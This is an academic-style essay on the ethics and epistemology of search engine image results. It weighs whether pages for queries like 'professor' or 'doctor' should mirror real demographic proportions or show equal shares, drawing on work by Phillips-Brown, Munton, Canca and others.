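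Habgood-Coote (2024), in *Search Engines, White Ignorance, and the Social Epistemology of Technology*, rejects the comparison of search results with testimony, because people usually type keywords rather than questions, and someone who answers a question doesn't normally reply with a ranked list. He thinks a search engine is more like a library's classification system, which sorts material by subject. The Institute of Network Cultures' *Evaluating Google as an Epistemic Tool* (2012) had already questioned whether a search engine gives testimony or is responsible for the contents of the material it surveys.

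Habgood-Coote argues that a classification system can distort a subject even if it asserts nothing and each item in it is accurate and relevant. His example is a library shelf labelled "Britain" that holds only books about England, which misrepresents Britain however good the books are. He extends the point to image search, where he thinks people usually take the results to be characteristic or representative. Results for "dog" would not be characteristic of the species if every dog wore a bandana, and they would not represent the variety of breeds if every dog were a Leonberger.

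These examples support a weaker standard than mirroring. Twenty dogs of twenty breeds would represent the variety of breeds, even if some were rarer than others. The library needs books about Wales and Scotland, but nobody would expect their share of the shelf to match their share of the British population. On the classification view, a page of twenty male professors is clearly defective, but the view doesn't settle whether the page should include eight women or ten.

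The accuracy argument doesn't depend on settling this dispute. A thermometer that is two degrees out asserts nothing, but it misinforms people because they rely on it. A skewed results page can also misinform people if they rely on it as a sample. Munton (2022) similarly argues in *Answering machines* that we can fault a search engine on epistemic grounds even if it satisfies its users, because it changes which information is easy to reach and so shapes the collective imagination.

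People agree on what a thermometer measures, but not on which population a page of search results for "professor" is a sample of. Even an accurate proportion can mislead people who apply it to circumstances where it doesn't hold.

### Is copying the world neutral?

A search company has to make a choice to get its results to match the world, although the neutrality argument is appealing because copying the facts seems to avoid one. When search companies ranked pictures in their usual way, about 21% of the results for "professor" showed women, and raising this to the real-world figure of 42% would have required a deliberate adjustment. Canca thinks the pool of pictures tagged "professor" is probably skewed before they are ranked, because the people who tag them have biases. Clicks can then make the skew worse.

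Search results also depend on decisions made outside the search engine. In 2019, during a public debate about these results, the picture in Wikipedia's entry for "professor" was changed to one of the novelist Toni Morrison, which made her the first result on Google Images. By May 2021 the entry showed Einstein. If neutrality means leaving the engine alone, it is an argument against making results mirror the world, since that may require adjusting them.

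*Algorithmic neutrality* (Phillips-Brown, 2024) defines a system as neutral only if values external to its aim play no role in how it delivers its results. For example, an agency whose legal aim is to save the most lives with its vaccines isn't neutral if it withholds them from provinces that the opposition governs. A search engine's usual aim is relevance, so a neutral one would rank pages by relevance alone.

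Phillips-Brown argues that a search engine can't rank pages by relevance alone. Suppose someone searches for "hurricane". One page explains in detail how hurricanes form but otherwise covers forest fires and an obscure storm. Another explains the formation only briefly but covers tornadoes and Hurricane Katrina. The first page has more information about hurricanes, while the second covers a better-known storm and a kind of disaster more similar to hurricanes. Each page is more relevant in some respects, and relevance itself doesn't determine how much weight each respect should get, so the engine has to use some other value to order them.

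The searcher's purpose sometimes determines how to weight the results, but a child who is curious about hurricanes has no purpose specific enough to do that.

Phillips-Brown also considers whether the engine could stay neutral by choosing at random. He imagines a newspaper that can interview only one of six presidential candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans. The newspaper can be neutral between candidates or between parties, but not both. If it draws from all six candidates, each has a one-in-six chance, but the Republicans as a party have twice the Democrats' chance. If it draws a party first and then a candidate from that party, the parties have equal chances, but each Democrat has a one-in-four chance and each Republican a one-in-eight chance.

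The representative and egalitarian views differ over whether individuals or groups should have an equal chance of appearing. An engine that gives every American professor the same chance will show 42% women on average. An engine that gives women and men the same chance as groups will show 50%, which makes each woman about 1.4 times as likely to appear as each man. Both engines treat something equally, so the second premise of the neutrality argument, that only the actual mix avoids taking sides, is wrong.

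Mirroring isn't neutral in Phillips-Brown's sense either, if the engine's aim is relevance. Suppose an engine needs to show one more woman to match the proportion of women on the faculty. If her picture is less relevant than the man's picture it replaces, the concern for proportions overrides relevance. If neither picture is more relevant, it only complements relevance by settling a choice that relevance left open. The concern for proportions is an external value in both cases, though the second is easier to defend. Phillips-Brown argues that some external value must play the complementary role, so the useful question is which one should.

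The company could avoid this result by changing the engine's aim. Phillips-Brown discusses an engine that aims at both relevance and truth. In December 2016, the top Google result for "did the Holocaust happen?" was a neo-Nazi page denying it. The page was relevant to the question, so ranking it highly served the aim of relevance, but not the combined aim of relevance and truth. Similarly, if an engine aimed at results that were both relevant and representative, concern for proportions would be part of its aim. But adopting that aim is a decision about what people should see, and critics argue that copying the proportions of an unjust world helps to keep it unjust.

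The company could also try to avoid choosing by letting users decide. Canca considers ranking by clicks but points out that people's clicks don't express an informed choice about the mix. Offering a setting would be better, but most people would keep the default, which the company would still have to choose.

### Which population?

To make search results for "professor" mirror the world, someone has to choose a place, a period, a definition of the job and, less obviously, whether to count people or pictures. Women are 42% of tenured and tenure-track faculty in the United States, but that doesn't establish that the results should match that group.

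Canca asks whether the results should reflect the local or the global ratio. Suppose country A has 100,000 professors, 42% of them women, and country B has 300,000, 20% of them women.

| Reference population | Share of women | Women on a page of twenty |
|---|---|---|
| Professors in country A | 42% | 8 |
| Professors in country B | 20% | 4 |
| All professors in both countries | 25.5% | 5 |
| Average of the two countries' shares | 31% | 6 |

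The last two rows are both international, but one gives equal weight to each professor and the other to each country, much like the newspaper's choice between candidates and parties. If the engine uses local figures, people in A and B will see quite different pictures of the same job. This suits a searcher who wants to know about nearby universities, but people in country B will see fewer female professors because they are less common there. A company that picks the global figure has decided that the searcher should see beyond the local situation.

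The engine could also define "local" by the searcher's region, city or university instead of their country. As Hear This Idea reports, Munton points out that a narrower group usually gives a better guess about an individual, but that narrowing it far enough leaves only that individual. Results for "professor" that matched the searcher's own department would be close to a staff directory.

How the job is defined also matters. American students often call any university teacher "professor", including those on temporary contracts, whom the 42% figure leaves out. British universities have traditionally kept the title for their highest rank. A company that counts only secure posts is choosing to leave temporary teachers out of the profession the page should depict.

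A broader option is to count all adults, whatever their job. The page would still show only professors, but about ten of the twenty would be women, and its ethnic mix would match that of the general population. This fails the accuracy test if searchers take the page to show who the professors are, because it would overstate women's share of the American profession by eight percentage points. Someone might still defend the page as showing who can become a professor.

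The query doesn't specify a period either. Einstein died in 1955, so he belongs on a page that represents professors past and present but not on one that represents current professors. Including past professors would usually lower the share of women, because universities excluded or discouraged women for so long. For other jobs, including the past could raise it. A page for "programmer" that matched the ENIAC programming team of the 1940s would show only women.

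The choice of period depends on whether the page should describe an occupation's history or its current state. A company that chooses the current state would also have to update its figures continuously to keep them accurate, as Canca notes.

Finally, the page could represent published photographs instead of people. Narayanan and De Cremer quote Google's description of its results as a "reflection of the content publicly available on the web". Granka recalls in *The Politics of Search* (2010) that scholars a decade earlier wanted search results to reflect the diversity of authors and viewpoints online. This makes some sense for opinions, because the searcher wants to survey what has been published. But a page of professors would then copy the decisions of photographers, editors and picture agencies about whom to show. If Canca is right about the tagged pictures, this page would have far fewer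 than eight women.

Even this reference population depends on choices the company makes. A famous portrait of Einstein may appear on thousands of websites, and the company must decide whether to count it once or thousands of times. The ranking method can then change the mix again. Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *From authority to similarity*, found that Google Search ranks by authority, based on links between websites, whereas Google Images ranks by similarity, based on computer vision. If similarity ranking favours pictures that look like many others, it could make the most common type of professor even more common in the results than in the reference population.

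A company has to make these choices again for each attribute. Canca lists race, ability, age and socio-economic background as further candidates for accurate representation. Official statistics on professors' class background are much rarer than statistics on their gender, and a portrait doesn't reveal class. A company will probably match results to the world only on attributes that have statistics and that viewers can see, so groups that differ in other ways won't get the same protection.

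On the accuracy argument, the harm comes from mistaken beliefs, so the right reference population is the one that searchers form beliefs about. A student in Canada considering an academic career probably wants to know about present-day Canadian universities. A costume designer for a film set in the 1950s wants to know about the past, and a researcher studying media stereotypes wants to see published photographs. But all three may type the same word, and many people who type it have no definite population in mind. The company must therefore choose for them by deciding which mistakes matter most.

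### A standard that others can check

Defenders of mirroring can reply that a reference population doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. Suppose a company announces that its "professor" page matches the gender mix of tenured and tenure-track faculty in the United States. Anyone can look up the 42% figure, count the pictures and see that four women in twenty is too few. Critics can also argue that the company should have included temporary teachers or used global figures. If the company promises only a "fair" or "inclusive" mix, nobody can show by counting that it has failed.

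This is a good reason to prefer a stated population to a vague ideal, but not to equal shares, which are easier to check because they don't require outside statistics. Counting can show whether a page has ten women and ten men, or eight and twelve, but not which split the company should have aimed for.

The representative view has another advantage if its defenders rely on the accuracy argument, because they can then test their choice of population. They can ask people what they think the page depicts, and check how accurate people's estimates are before and after they see it. If most Americans took the page to show American professors, that would be evidence for using American figures. Egalitarians would need a different kind of defence for equal shares, since they don't claim that the page matches any population.

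Stating which population the results should represent also limits the search company's discretion, which is the more defensible part of the neutrality argument. A company that commits to published figures can't adjust the page whenever it prefers a different result. But this works only if the company names the population before anyone counts the pictures. Otherwise, a company whose results for "CEO" show one woman in twenty pictures could say afterwards that it had meant to represent the CEOs of the world's 500 largest companies.

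## Can group frequencies be irrelevant to a query?

If the share of women among doctors had no bearing on the query "doctor", nobody would have to choose a reference population for it. Suppose a child looks the word up in a dictionary and learns that a doctor is a person with a medical qualification who treats people who are ill. The lexicographers did not have to count anyone to write that entry, and they would not have to change it if women went from a third of the profession to two thirds.

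Fazelpour and De-Arteaga compare a search engine to a dictionary only in passing. A fuller version of the argument has four steps:

1. What a doctor is does not depend on how many doctors are women.
2. Some people who search for "doctor" want to know what a doctor is.
3. Search results should not depend on facts that have no bearing on what the searcher wants to know.
4. Therefore, the results for these people should not depend on how many doctors are women.

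The first premise is hard to dispute. The second is more plausible than it may seem, because people now use search tools for things they used to look up in reference books. In September 2025, the dictionary publisher Merriam-Webster and its parent company, Encyclopedia Britannica, sued Perplexity AI, whose "answer engine" responds to queries with written answers. They accused Perplexity of copying their content and drawing visitors away from their websites, according to Prospect's *Who answers to the answer engine?* (2025).

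Image results can also serve as a definition of the search term. According to Mic's *How a Simple Google Image Search Exposes Society's Most Harmful Stereotypes*, web search points people to answers elsewhere, but a page of image results is often the answer itself, and the pictures together convey a "Platonic ideal" of the term. In one of the article's examples, Google's results for "beauty" showed only women, many of them putting on make-up.

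For a query like "beauty", there may be no group frequencies to match. No data shows how many beautiful people belong to each group, so nobody can say what mix of pictures would be representative. "Powerful person", another of Mic's queries, is only slightly easier. A company could match the gender mix of the world's heads of government, but it would first have to decide that being powerful means running a country, and the searcher may want to know what makes someone powerful.

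The words of a query seldom reveal whether someone wants a definition. Phillips-Brown points out that a person who types "hurricane" might want to know what a hurricane is, how many people hurricanes kill, or whether global warming makes them stronger. Even a complete question can be ambiguous. When a priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, Sutton replied that banks were where the money was. The priest wanted to know why Sutton stole at all, but Sutton explained why he stole from banks rather than from somewhere else. If each typed the question into a search engine, different pages would be relevant to each.

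Most adults know what a doctor is, so people are more likely to want a definition when they search for "actuary" or "phlebotomist" than for "doctor". But the argument doesn't strictly require anyone to want a definition. A teacher who needs a picture of a doctor for a slide isn't asking about the make-up of the profession either. A broader second premise could include everyone whose purpose doesn't depend on the share of women in the profession.

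The third premise needs the most support. Suppose an illustrator drawing a dog for a dictionary sketches the first one she meets in the park. It will probably be a Labrador, because Labradors are common there. The mix of breeds in the park has then influenced the entry even though it has no bearing on what a dog is, and there is nothing wrong with the drawing. Perhaps results for "doctor" could follow the make-up of the profession just as harmlessly. Phillips-Brown's view that relevance alone can't always determine a ranking strengthens this objection. An engine needs some other way to choose between equally relevant pictures, and it could follow frequencies. A defender of the dictionary argument has to explain why that is a bad way to choose.

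### What people learn from the mix

Munton's work suggests an explanation. In *Answering machines*, she defends epistemic norms that are separate from moral and political norms and from users' goals. These norms extend to a search engine's effect on the categories people think with.

Suppose everyone who searches for "surgeon" just wants a picture for a slide. They all find one quickly, after seeing nineteen men and one woman, and none of them forms a belief about the share of women in surgery. But after enough pages like this, the word "surgeon" may bring a man to mind, and a "female surgeon" may start to seem like a special kind of surgeon. If so, the results have changed people's concept of a surgeon, even though every user is satisfied and every picture is accurate.

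The illustrator's Labrador is less of a worry, because her readers meet plenty of other dogs. Most people meet few surgeons and even fewer chief executives, so more of what they know about these people comes from pictures. A search engine also reaches far more people than an illustrator. *Did You Find It on the Internet?* put the number of Google searches at over 7 billion a day in 2021. And search engines respond to the habits they help to form. The researcher Douglas Guilbeault notes that when people click on pictures of female nurses or male bankers, similar pictures become more likely to appear in later searches (Stanford University, 2024).

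This gives some support to the third premise but relies on the first. Results that make people think of surgeons as men distort the category only if being a man isn't part of being a surgeon. Nobody would call it a distortion if people came to think of surgeons as medically trained. So the comparison with a dictionary helps to identify the traits that don't belong to a category, and Munton's norms give a reason not to let search results attach those traits to it. Munton's general claim doesn't imply that results should ignore frequencies, since someone could accept it and still think that the best categories reflect how things actually are.

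In *Beyond accuracy*, Munton (2019) offers a reply to that person. She distinguishes the accuracy of a statistical belief from its projectability, which is whether someone can reliably extend the statistic to new cases. She argues that people who believe a statistic also have an implicit idea of the circumstances in which it would hold. This idea can be wrong even if the statistic is right, and then lead to further mistakes.

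In an example from Hear This Idea, a friend is wondering whether to have her Dalmatian spayed. You look up the figures, find that nearly all Dalmatians in Britain are infertile, and tell her not to bother. The figure is correct, but the dogs are infertile because their owners have them spayed, so it can't help you predict what will happen to a dog that is left unspayed.

A results page that matches real-world frequencies can invite the same mistake. Suppose that 28% of the pictures for "CEO" show women, matching the share among American chief executives. That figure would help someone estimate how many women will attend a meeting of American chief executives, but it would be a poor guide to how many women would run companies if boards recruited differently, or to whether a particular girl would be good at the job. The pictures don't show what produced the 28%, so searchers have to supply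 their own explanation. Hear This Idea reports Munton's view that people tend to treat such differences as part of a group's nature.

A better reference population wouldn't solve this problem. Hear This Idea distinguishes projectability from generalisability, which is whether a result holds for other groups in the actual world. A company can check whether its figures generalise by collecting data from more countries, but even data from every country wouldn't establish what the share would be under different laws, schools or hiring practices. So a page could meet every requirement of the accuracy argument and still be a bad guide to what could change.

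Equal shares don't avoid the problem, because a searcher can project 50% as carelessly as 28%, and 50% isn't even accurate for American chief executives. A searcher can also project too little. In Hear This Idea's example, older people may sprint more slowly partly because nobody expects them to be fast, but they would still be slower without those expectations. Showing sprinters of every age in equal numbers might suggest that age makes no difference to sprinting. It is very difficult to work out how much of a gap would remain in a fairer society, because researchers can't rerun history without the prejudice.

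The defender of the dictionary argument doesn't need to know the size of that gap, because being a man is not part of what makes someone a surgeon, whatever share of surgeons would be women in a fairer society. Munton's account of projectability therefore supports the view that an accurate proportion can be the wrong thing to teach, but it doesn't establish which proportion to teach instead.

Munton's account of prejudice is relevant to how the pictures are arranged. In *Prejudice as the misattribution of salience*, she argues that some prejudice consists entirely in how easily different pieces of information come to mind. A person can be prejudiced against a group without any false beliefs about it, if their attention is unduly organised around that category. Hear This Idea gives the example of a library that stocks only novels by men. Nothing in the catalogue is false, but novels by women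 are much harder to find out about.

On a page of nineteen male surgeons and one female surgeon, the woman's gender is probably the first thing people notice about her. Vision experiments have found that people spot an object very quickly if a single feature sets it apart from everything around it, though Hear This Idea says that the analogy with how people notice social groups is vague. On a well-mixed page, gender doesn't make anyone stand out, and the pictures have the operating theatre in common. An engine could lose this benefit by putting equal numbers of men and women in separate labelled rows. That layout would make gender the main way of dividing up surgeons, although a dictionary definition of "surgeon" doesn't mention it.

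Epistemic and practical standards may also conflict. According to the publisher's description of Munton's later book, *Priority and prejudice* (2025), which has a chapter on search engines, we should build just societies in which the epistemically best patterns of attention have only minor practical drawbacks. This implies that the drawbacks may be major in an unjust society. A defender of equal shares therefore can't assume that the fairest page is also the best one for knowledge.

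### From ignoring frequencies to equal shares

If the dictionary argument works, some results should not depend on group frequencies. Equal shares follow only if the ranking rule also treats the groups symmetrically and there is a fixed list of categories.

A symmetric rule treats all groups alike, so if two groups swapped their shares in the world, the rule would swap their shares on the page. Suppose that a symmetric rule is also frequency-insensitive, and that it gives women a share of x and men a share of y. If men and women swap their shares of the profession, women must now get y because the rule is symmetric. But women must also still get x, because a frequency-insensitive rule leaves the page unchanged, so x = y. The same reasoning applies to any two groups on a longer list, so if there are n categories and everyone on the page is in exactly one of them, each category must have a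 share of 1/n.

Neither condition is enough without the other, as three rules for a page of twenty pictures show.

| Rule | Frequency-insensitive? | Symmetric? |
|---|---|---|
| Match the population | No | Yes |
| Always show five women and fifteen men | Yes | No |
| Always show ten women and ten men | Yes | Yes |

A rule that matches the population is symmetric in this sense, because it would show mostly women if most members of the profession were women. The principle that an engine should treat groups alike is therefore compatible with both representative and egalitarian diversity.

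The meaning of "doctor" doesn't justify making a frequency-insensitive rule symmetric. It gives no reason to favour men over women, but it gives no reason to show them in equal numbers either. Similarly, right angles aren't part of the definition of a triangle, and nobody expects half the triangles in a geometry textbook to have one. An author who drew only equilateral triangles would be making a mistake, because pupils might conclude that a triangle must have equal sides. The author has to vary the sides to prevent this, but doesn't have to show each kind of triangle equally often.

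Similarly, an engine can show that a doctor may be of any gender by showing a good number of both men and women. Seven women and thirteen men would do this about as well as ten and ten. The dictionary argument therefore rules out a page of twenty men, and probably a page with a single woman, but allows a wide range of mixes. Within this range, equal shares are easier to justify in practice. A company that always shows seven women will have to explain why there aren't more, and it may not have a good answer if it can no longer cite frequencies. Moral reasons could also narrow the range, but they don't come from the meaning of the word "doctor".

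The fixed list of categories causes more trouble, because revising it can change the results even when nothing has changed in the world or in the meaning of "doctor". Suppose an engine gives equal shares of the page to four ethnic categories, Black, white, Latino and Asian, so that each gets 25%. The company then decides that "Asian" is too broad and replaces it with East Asian, South Asian and Southeast Asian. Each of the six categories now gets a sixth of the page, so Asian people get 50%. On a page of twelve pictures, they go from three to six, while each of the other groups goes from three to two.

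Splitting one of n equal categories into k parts raises its combined share from 1/n to k/(n + k − 1). This affected Oesterling and colleagues' test with five equal racial categories, where "Asian" and "Indian" were separate and together got 40% of the results. A single category for both would have got 25%.

Matching a population doesn't have this problem. If 7% of a profession is Asian, the shares of East, South and Southeast Asian members add up to 7%, however finely anyone divides the group. A representative page therefore changes when the population changes but not when someone splits a category, while the reverse is true of an egalitarian page. Any rule that gives equal shares on every list of categories must be affected by splits. With two categories, A and B, it gives A half the page, but if A is split in two, it gives A's parts two thirds between them.

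An egalitarian therefore needs a reason to prefer one list of ethnic categories to another, and a dictionary can't provide it, since the entry for "doctor" doesn't mention ethnicity. If a company used the categories in the national census, its results could still depend on group frequencies, because statisticians often give a group its own category only when it is large enough to report on, and put smaller groups together under "other". If one of these smaller groups grew and got its own category, its share of the page would jump.

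Weighting categories by similarity would reduce the problem. If an engine treated the three Asian categories as very similar, splitting them would add little to their combined share. But the similarity scores would then largely determine how much of the page each group gets.

Combining attributes lengthens the list further, and a page of results soon has too few places to show every combination. Canca thinks equal representation would have to cover them all, and asks whether the results would still be relevant, useful or informative.

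Equal shares are only one of several ways to ignore group frequencies. An engine could respond to "doctor" with drawings of a stethoscope or an empty consulting room. It could show one portrait at a time, alternating daily between a woman and a man. It could show only one example of each group, or guarantee one of each and fill the remaining places with an editor's fixed selection.

Drawings without people are the closest thing to a definition and don't require a list of categories, but they are no use to someone who wants a picture of a doctor. Rotation gives each group an equal share in the long run, but a child who looks up the word once will see only a man or only a woman, and so won't see the variation that would teach her that gender doesn't matter. Showing one example of each group includes everyone on the list but has the same problem with categories as equal shares. The dictionary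 argument doesn't determine which of these to show, and a company that took it literally might well choose the drawing of a stethoscope.

Shuffling image results at random doesn't ignore group frequencies, because any part of the shuffled list will have, on average, the same mix as the whole. A team that included Chirag Shah of the University of Washington designed three algorithms to make image results less homogeneous, and the simplest one shuffles the results. If 30 of the 100 most relevant pictures show women, a random 20 of the 100 will include six pictures of women on average. If 50 showed women, the average would be ten. A shuffle needs no information about gender, and its main benefit is that pictures of women don't all end up at the bottom.

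### How far is a search engine like a dictionary?

A dictionary can define a doctor as "a person who treats the sick" and leave out everything else about that person. Any photograph of a doctor also shows apparent age, skin colour and build, and usually gender, so a search engine can't avoid giving viewers information that the definition omits, however carefully it selects its photographs. Words can sometimes add information too, as in German, where a doctor is either an *Arzt*, which can mean a male doctor or a doctor of any gender, or an *Ärztin*, which means a female doctor.

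The defender can reply that a set of photographs, unlike a single one, can show doctors who are old and young, men and women, and so avoid tying being a doctor to any of these traits. An editor of a children's picture dictionary could likewise draw several different doctors. This reply is convincing for people who look at the whole page. It is much weaker for those who look only at the top picture, which gets the most attention, because that picture has to show somebody in particular. Even for people who see the whole page, no mix removes the information completely, since someone who sees ten women and ten men may conclude that half of all doctors are women.

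Another problem with the comparison is that dictionaries depend on how the world happens to be, because lexicographers record usage, which changes with the world. "Computer" once meant a person who did calculations for a living. As machines took over the work, human computers became rare, so people stopped using the word that way, and dictionaries now give the machine as its main meaning.

Dictionaries have also reflected the prejudices of the people whose usage they record. In 2016, the anthropologist Michael Oman-Reagan criticised an Oxford dictionary for illustrating the word "rabid" with the phrase "a rabid feminist". Its example for "housework" was about a woman who still did all of it. Oxford University Press said that its examples came from real use and did not express its own views, but it apologised for answering him flippantly and promised to review the example. In 2019, Maria Beatrice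 Giovanardi started a petition about the publisher's entries for "woman", which listed insults such as "bitch" as synonyms. More than 30,000 people signed it, and the publisher revised the entries in 2020. One change was to describe a woman as a person's, rather than a man's, wife, girlfriend or lover.

A defender can reply that definitions depend on how people use words, but not directly on how many members each group has. Lexicographers would have a reason to change the entry for "doctor" if people stopped applying the word to men, but not just because more women had qualified. The complaint about "rabid" supports part of the argument. Oman-Reagan could object to the example because being a feminist isn't part of what "rabid" means, and Oxford could replace the example without changing the definition.

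But this reply changes the comparison. If photographs correspond to anything in a dictionary, they correspond to the example sentences, not the definitions. Like a photograph, an example usually has to be about someone in particular, and the publisher's defence of its examples resembles a search company's defence that its results reflect what is on the web. People expect examples to avoid suggesting things that aren't part of the meaning, which supports the dictionary argument. But they also expect examples to be typical, which depends on frequencies. A sentence about a nineteen-year-old surgeon would be a bad example for "surgeon", although no definition of the word gives a minimum age.

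Another difference is that editors write a dictionary's entries, whereas a search engine ranks documents that other people have published. Search Engine Journal looked at the code of a stock-photo page showing a Black doctor and found the words of the search query in the heading and close to the picture. It also found that hardly anyone searches for "white doctor", and suggested that publishers don't use the phrase either, but label such pictures "doctor". If this is right, publishers add an ethnic label mainly when a doctor isn't white, so a search for "doctor" that relies on their text will tend to return white doctors.

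The defender can answer that an engine's usual method doesn't determine what it ought to achieve. Phillips-Brown quotes Munton's similar point that, although companies run all the major search engines for profit, making a profit is not conceptually part of a search engine's task. Copying publishers' labelling habits could likewise be a side effect of how engines work today. When an engine has a thousand suitable pictures of doctors and shows twenty, the task of finding documents doesn't require the twenty to have the same mix as the thousand.

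This is a good reply about the selection, but finding documents is much closer to an engine's task than making money is. An engine can show only what exists, so if few published pictures show older women as surgeons, it may have to choose between a less varied page and less relevant pictures. Unlike a dictionary editor, who can correct a whole entry, an engine also has no control over the pages its pictures link to. *Did You Find It on the Internet?* points out that a page of results could show equal numbers of men and women while the pictures of women linked to articles that dispute gender equality.

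Finally, some traits are part of what the searcher is asking for. A nun is by definition a woman, so a page showing ten women and ten men would be a bad result for "nun". The query would still count as open-ended under Gleason and colleagues' criteria because it contains no name or demographic word. A search engine therefore has to use the meaning of "nun" to detect that the query specifies women.

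This case is easy for the defender, who can use the dictionary as a test. The results should have the traits that the definition mentions and vary in others. A page for "nun" should show only women, but of different ages and ethnic groups. "President of the United States" is harder. The definition doesn't exclude women, but every president so far has been a man, so an equal page would have to include fictional presidents or women who never held the office. The defender can say that this query is really about a short list of known people, much like a query that names one of them. That seems right, but it means the definition can't be the only test. "Nobel laureate", for example, could be a request for the list or for an explanation of what a laureate is.

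The query "student" is a harder case for this test. A dictionary doesn't define students by age, so age should vary freely. With five equal age bands from the teens to over sixty, a page of twenty pictures would include four students over sixty. Many people would find this odd, and not because they are prejudiced against older students. The defender could accept the odd result, or could say that most students are young because people generally study before they start work, whereas most surgeons were men for so long because medical schools and hospitals kept women out. This distinction is sensible, but it depends on what causes the frequencies and whether they would persist if people had a fair choice, which a dictionary doesn't cover. The defender would then have to answer the same difficult questions about causes that arise when someone projects a statistic.

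## Does justice call for departing from the world's proportions?

Someone can think that women's share of professorships is an important fact about the profession and still object to copying it in search results. The share may result partly from discrimination, and a page that copies it may help preserve it. Canca makes a version of this argument in *Did You Find It on the Internet?*. She thinks it reasonable to trace the shortage of female professors to unjustified discrimination and to social structures that stop talented women from rising, and she expects search results that amplify stereotypes to make the shortage worse.

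The argument from unjust causes differs from the dictionary argument, which holds that the share of women is irrelevant to what a professor is. If women were rare among professors only because few of them wanted the job, for reasons unconnected with unfair treatment, the argument from unjust causes would fail, but the dictionary argument would be just as strong.

The argument from unjust causes has five steps:

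1. Discrimination has lowered women's share of professorships.
2. A page that copies this share shows mostly men.
3. People who see such pages come to expect professors to be men.
4. Because of this expectation, fewer women aim for the job, and committees are less likely to hire those who do.
5. Women's share therefore stays lower than it would otherwise be, and later pages copy it.

The last step leads back to the second, so the argument describes a feedback loop. The evidence for the steps is uneven. The first needs separate research on each profession. The second holds wherever women are a minority, as they are among American professors, and the pages that Canca examined showed women at only about half their actual share. Experiments on how search pictures affect viewers are relevant to the third. The fourth has good evidence, but most of it comes from classrooms, not search engines.

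How much the loop matters depends on how strongly pictures influence careers. In a simple model with invented numbers, half of each new generation of professors would be women if nothing held them back, and discrimination lowers this share by 10 percentage points. Pictures lower it further, by half of the gap between women's share of the page and 50% if the influence is strong, and by a tenth of the gap if it is weak. If women have more than half of the page, pictures raise their share of the profession instead.

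| Rule for the page | Women's long-run share of the profession, strong influence | Women's long-run share, weak influence |
|---|---|---|
| Show women at half their actual share | 20% | 37% |
| Match their actual share | 30% | 39% |
| Show equal numbers | 40% | 40% |
| Show 70% women | 50% | 42% |

If pictures have a strong influence and the page matches the profession's actual proportions, the profession settles at 30% women. The page is then 20 points short of an even split, so the pictures lower women's share by 10 points and discrimination lowers it by another 10. Showing equal numbers of women and men stops the page from adding to the gap but leaves the part that discrimination causes. A page with 70% women closes the whole gap if pictures have a strong influence, but no page can close it if their influence is weak.

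In the model, if discrimination ended, a page that matched women's actual share would only slow their recovery, because the remaining gap would shrink with each generation. A page that kept showing women at half their actual share would keep them at a third of the profession indefinitely if its influence were strong. The argument from unjust causes therefore counts more clearly against the pages Canca found than against pages that match the world.

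### What role models do

Canca supports the fourth step with research on role models. The most useful study is Porter and Serra's *Gender Differences in the Choice of Major* (2020), a field experiment at Southern Methodist University in Texas. Women made up nearly half of introductory economics students there but only about a fifth of economics graduates.

In spring 2016, the researchers randomly chose four of the ten introductory classes. Two women who had majored in economics at the university visited each class on separate days and talked for 15 minutes about their degree and career. One worked in operations at a sweets retailer, and the other was a senior marketing director at a communications company. Two female students had picked the speakers from a shortlist of eight women and ten men, based on their careers, communication skills and charisma. The speakers didn't know that the study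 was about women's choices, and their talks didn't discuss gender.

Porter and Serra compared the change from 2015 to 2016 in the visited classes with the change in the other classes, using records on 627 women. The visits raised the share of women who majored in economics by 8 percentage points, from a baseline of 9%, and the share who took the intermediate course within a year by 11 points, from about 12%. Men's choices didn't detectably change. Most of the women who switched seem to have come from the humanities, and women from the visited classes did at least as well as the others on the department's common exam.

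Ten classes is a small number to randomise, and the groups differed. In 2016, women were 38% of the students in the visited classes and 51% in the others, and those in the visited classes had slightly lower grades. When the researchers kept only classes whose teacher and timetable had stayed the same, the effect on majoring was about as large but less certain. There were no male speakers, so the results don't show how much the speakers' gender mattered compared with their charisma or unusual careers.

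Patnaik, Pauley and colleagues (2024), in *The impacts of same and opposite gender alumni speakers on interest*, found that talks by male and female alumni increased the number of students who went on to intermediate economics by 9–12% on average. According to the abstract of the 2023 working paper, reproduced on the blog Marginal Revolution, male speakers increased men's take-up by 36% and female speakers increased women's by 40%. If so, a line-up of male speakers widens the gender gap by attracting more men, as well as missing a chance to attract women.

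Some evidence suggests that these effects extend to careers. In an experiment described in SSES Learning Lab's *The Role Model Effect Is Real*, business students spent a semester working in teams with randomly assigned male or female entrepreneurs. Six years later, women who had worked with female entrepreneurs were 10% more likely to pursue careers in young firms. In *The Labor Market Impacts of a College Role Model Intervention*, Porter and Serra (2025) registered a follow-up that uses LinkedIn data to look for effects on their former students' wages, but the registration gives no results.

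Meeting a role model is different from seeing a thumbnail. The Texas students spent half an hour with two charismatic graduates of their own university and could ask them questions, while someone who searches for "economist" may glance at photos of twenty strangers for a few seconds.

The way the visits worked makes the comparison weaker still. Afterwards, 22% of women in the visited classes listed marketing or management as jobs for economics graduates, compared with 6% in the other classes. They had learned something, but none of the women who listed these jobs went on to major in economics. Porter and Serra tentatively conclude that the speakers inspired students more than they informed them. A photograph can show people that female economists exist, but is much less likely to inspire them.

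Evidence on less personal contact is mixed. Porter and Serra cite a study in Uganda in which a film about a female role model improved students' exam results, especially girls', and one in Brazil in which soap operas with childless or one-child heroines led women to have fewer children. Biroli, Di Girolamo and colleagues (2025) found in *Talent Is Everywhere, Opportunity Is Not* that short online mentoring sessions made Italian pupils more likely to choose academic school tracks. So people can be influenced through a screen, though in these studies they got a story or a conversation. By contrast, researchers at Oregon State University tested mass emails about careers in economics and found that they may widen the gender gap, according to WIA Report's *Oregon State University Scholars Explore How to Get More Women Students* (2021).

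Search results reach far more people than any speaker, so even a tiny effect per view could add up. The role-model studies make this plausible but don't show that it happens. Similarly, the hiring research that Canca cites indicates that gender stereotypes hurt women's chances of getting jobs that men have traditionally held, but it doesn't establish that search results produce those stereotypes.

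### Noble's critique and white ignorance

In 2011, Safiya Noble was looking for activities for her preteen stepdaughter and the girl's cousins. She typed "black girls" into Google and got a page full of pornography. The episode led to *Algorithms of Oppression* (Noble, 2018), which studies searches from 2009 to 2015 and is probably the best-known critique of how search engines portray people.

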